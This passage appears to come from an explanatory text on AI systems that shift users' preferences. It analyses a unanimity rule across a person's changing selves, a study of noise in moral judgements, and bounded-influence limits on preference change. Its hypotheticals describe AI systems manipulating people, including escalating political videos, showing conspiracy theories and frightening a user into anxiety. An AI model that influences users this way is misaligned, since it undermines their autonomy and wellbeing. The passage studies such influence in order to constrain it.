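$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every reachable }\theta$$

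Among the policies that pass, the rule excludes any policy if another is better for at least one self and no worse for the others. The remaining policies are Pareto efficient. The idea comes from game theory, where a deal should leave no participant wanting to drop out.

The example of Taylor, who is stuck between two careers, shows how the rule can permit influence. The numbers are invented to fit the preferences that Carroll and colleagues describe.

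| Judge | Stay stuck | Become a cook | Become a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck Taylor | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Taylor as a cook | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Taylor as a teacher | 0 | 4 | 10 |

Encouraging either career passes, and inaction is ruled out because both careers are better for everyone. The rule doesn't determine which career to encourage, but it also doesn't require comparing one self's scores with another's. However, if Taylor as a cook would rather be stuck than teach, encouraging teaching fails, even though the cook would never exist if Taylor became a teacher. Pettigrew, by contrast, counts only the selves who exist in a given history.

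For Bob, the rule permits only inaction. Natural Bob loses 110 points each time the system shows a conspiracy theory, so he vetoes every policy that might show one, regardless of which Bob the system starts with. The rule also forbids nudging Diana to exercise. If silence is worth 0, the rule permits challenging therapy sessions for Charlie, because it compares each session with silence instead of with the session he likes best, and even the original Charlie scores a challenging session at 2. But it also permits endless reassurance, and neither policy is better than the other for both Charlies.

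Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would often recommend inaction, which always passes because the rule compares inaction with itself. Carroll and colleagues agree that this is the rule's main weakness. They reply that if a system can take no action that every self would accept, its designers should consider whether to build it at all.

The rule can also be too permissive. The unhappy parent's case passes, since both selves prefer that life. Carroll and colleagues also list frightening the man who drinks too little water as a best policy under ParetoUD. Once anxious, he would be even more disappointed with one unit of water than with two, so both selves prefer the result. His anxiety doesn't count against the policy because it lowers the anxious self's score for both amounts.

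### People also change their answers without being influenced

All these tests depend on knowing what someone prefers, and people's answers vary even when no system is trying to change them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, where the patients differed in features such as expected years of life gained, number of dependants and past violent crimes. The study had five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which appeared twice in every session. Of the 1,410 participants, the researchers analysed the 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

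On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated question about 6–20% of the time, depending on the question. They were less consistent when the choice involved more trade-offs. If someone departs from their usual answer 20% of the time at random, two of their answers to the same question will differ 32% of the time. A different answer after an interaction is therefore weak evidence that the interaction changed the person's mind.

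The researchers also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session, and a person's models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. They then trained AI models to predict the choices. One type of model, trained separately for each person, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both relatively unstable than for the 147 people who were stable in both ways. For a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points.

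Some people relied on fewer features in later sessions, perhaps because they were tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues say that a system should ignore changes caused by tiredness and follow those that come from working out what matters, but that choices alone don't show which has happened. Averaging someone's answers makes sense if the differences are noise, but if the person has changed their mind, the average may describe a view they never held. The study involved laypeople making hypothetical choices over a short period, so it shows little about how moral views change over years.

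### Limiting how far a system can move someone

If designers can't tell good changes from bad ones, they can limit the size of the change. Kanwal and Tran call this bounded influence. They measure how far a person's expected preferences under the system's policy $\pi$ are from those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta_\theta(t)=d\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right)$$

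Here $d$ is a measure of distance. The system may use only policies that satisfy both

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta_\theta(t)\le B\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Delta_\theta(t)\le\delta_{\max}\ \text{ for every }t$$

where $B$ limits the total over the interaction, which ends at step $T$, and $\delta_{\max}$ limits the gap at any one step.

This would stop the political videos from escalating. Suppose the viewer would otherwise stay at level 0, $B$ is 10 and $\delta_{\max}$ is 1. If each video moved the viewer up one level, the differences from this baseline would total 55 over ten videos and break both limits. Moving the viewer to level 1 and keeping them there would bring the total to exactly 10. For piano lessons, the baseline could be a human teacher whose pupils advance one level per lesson. An AI tutor that kept pace with the teacher would then add nothing to the total, while one that taught nothing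 would break both limits.

The formula compares averages, so it can miss large shifts in preferences. If a number represents someone's political position, a feed that is equally likely to push them far left or far right leaves their expected position in the middle. Comparing the full range of possible outcomes would detect these shifts.

Bounded influence also limits both good and bad changes, so Kanwal and Tran combine it with other constraints. One requires that the person endorse what happened once it is over. As with other approval given afterwards, the system may have influenced it, but it means more if the system could not have changed the person's preferences much. Another constraint forbids the system from increasing, on average, the factual errors that shape someone's preferences. That could distinguish Bob's conspiracy theories from Diana's exercise, which are identical in Carroll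 and colleagues' model. However, it requires a reliable way to identify errors and does not cover moral disagreements.

Someone still has to choose the limits, the measure of distance and the baseline. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that these choices involve value judgements and say their framework makes them explicit. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing course is harmful, as with addiction. A strict limit could then prevent the system from helping enough.
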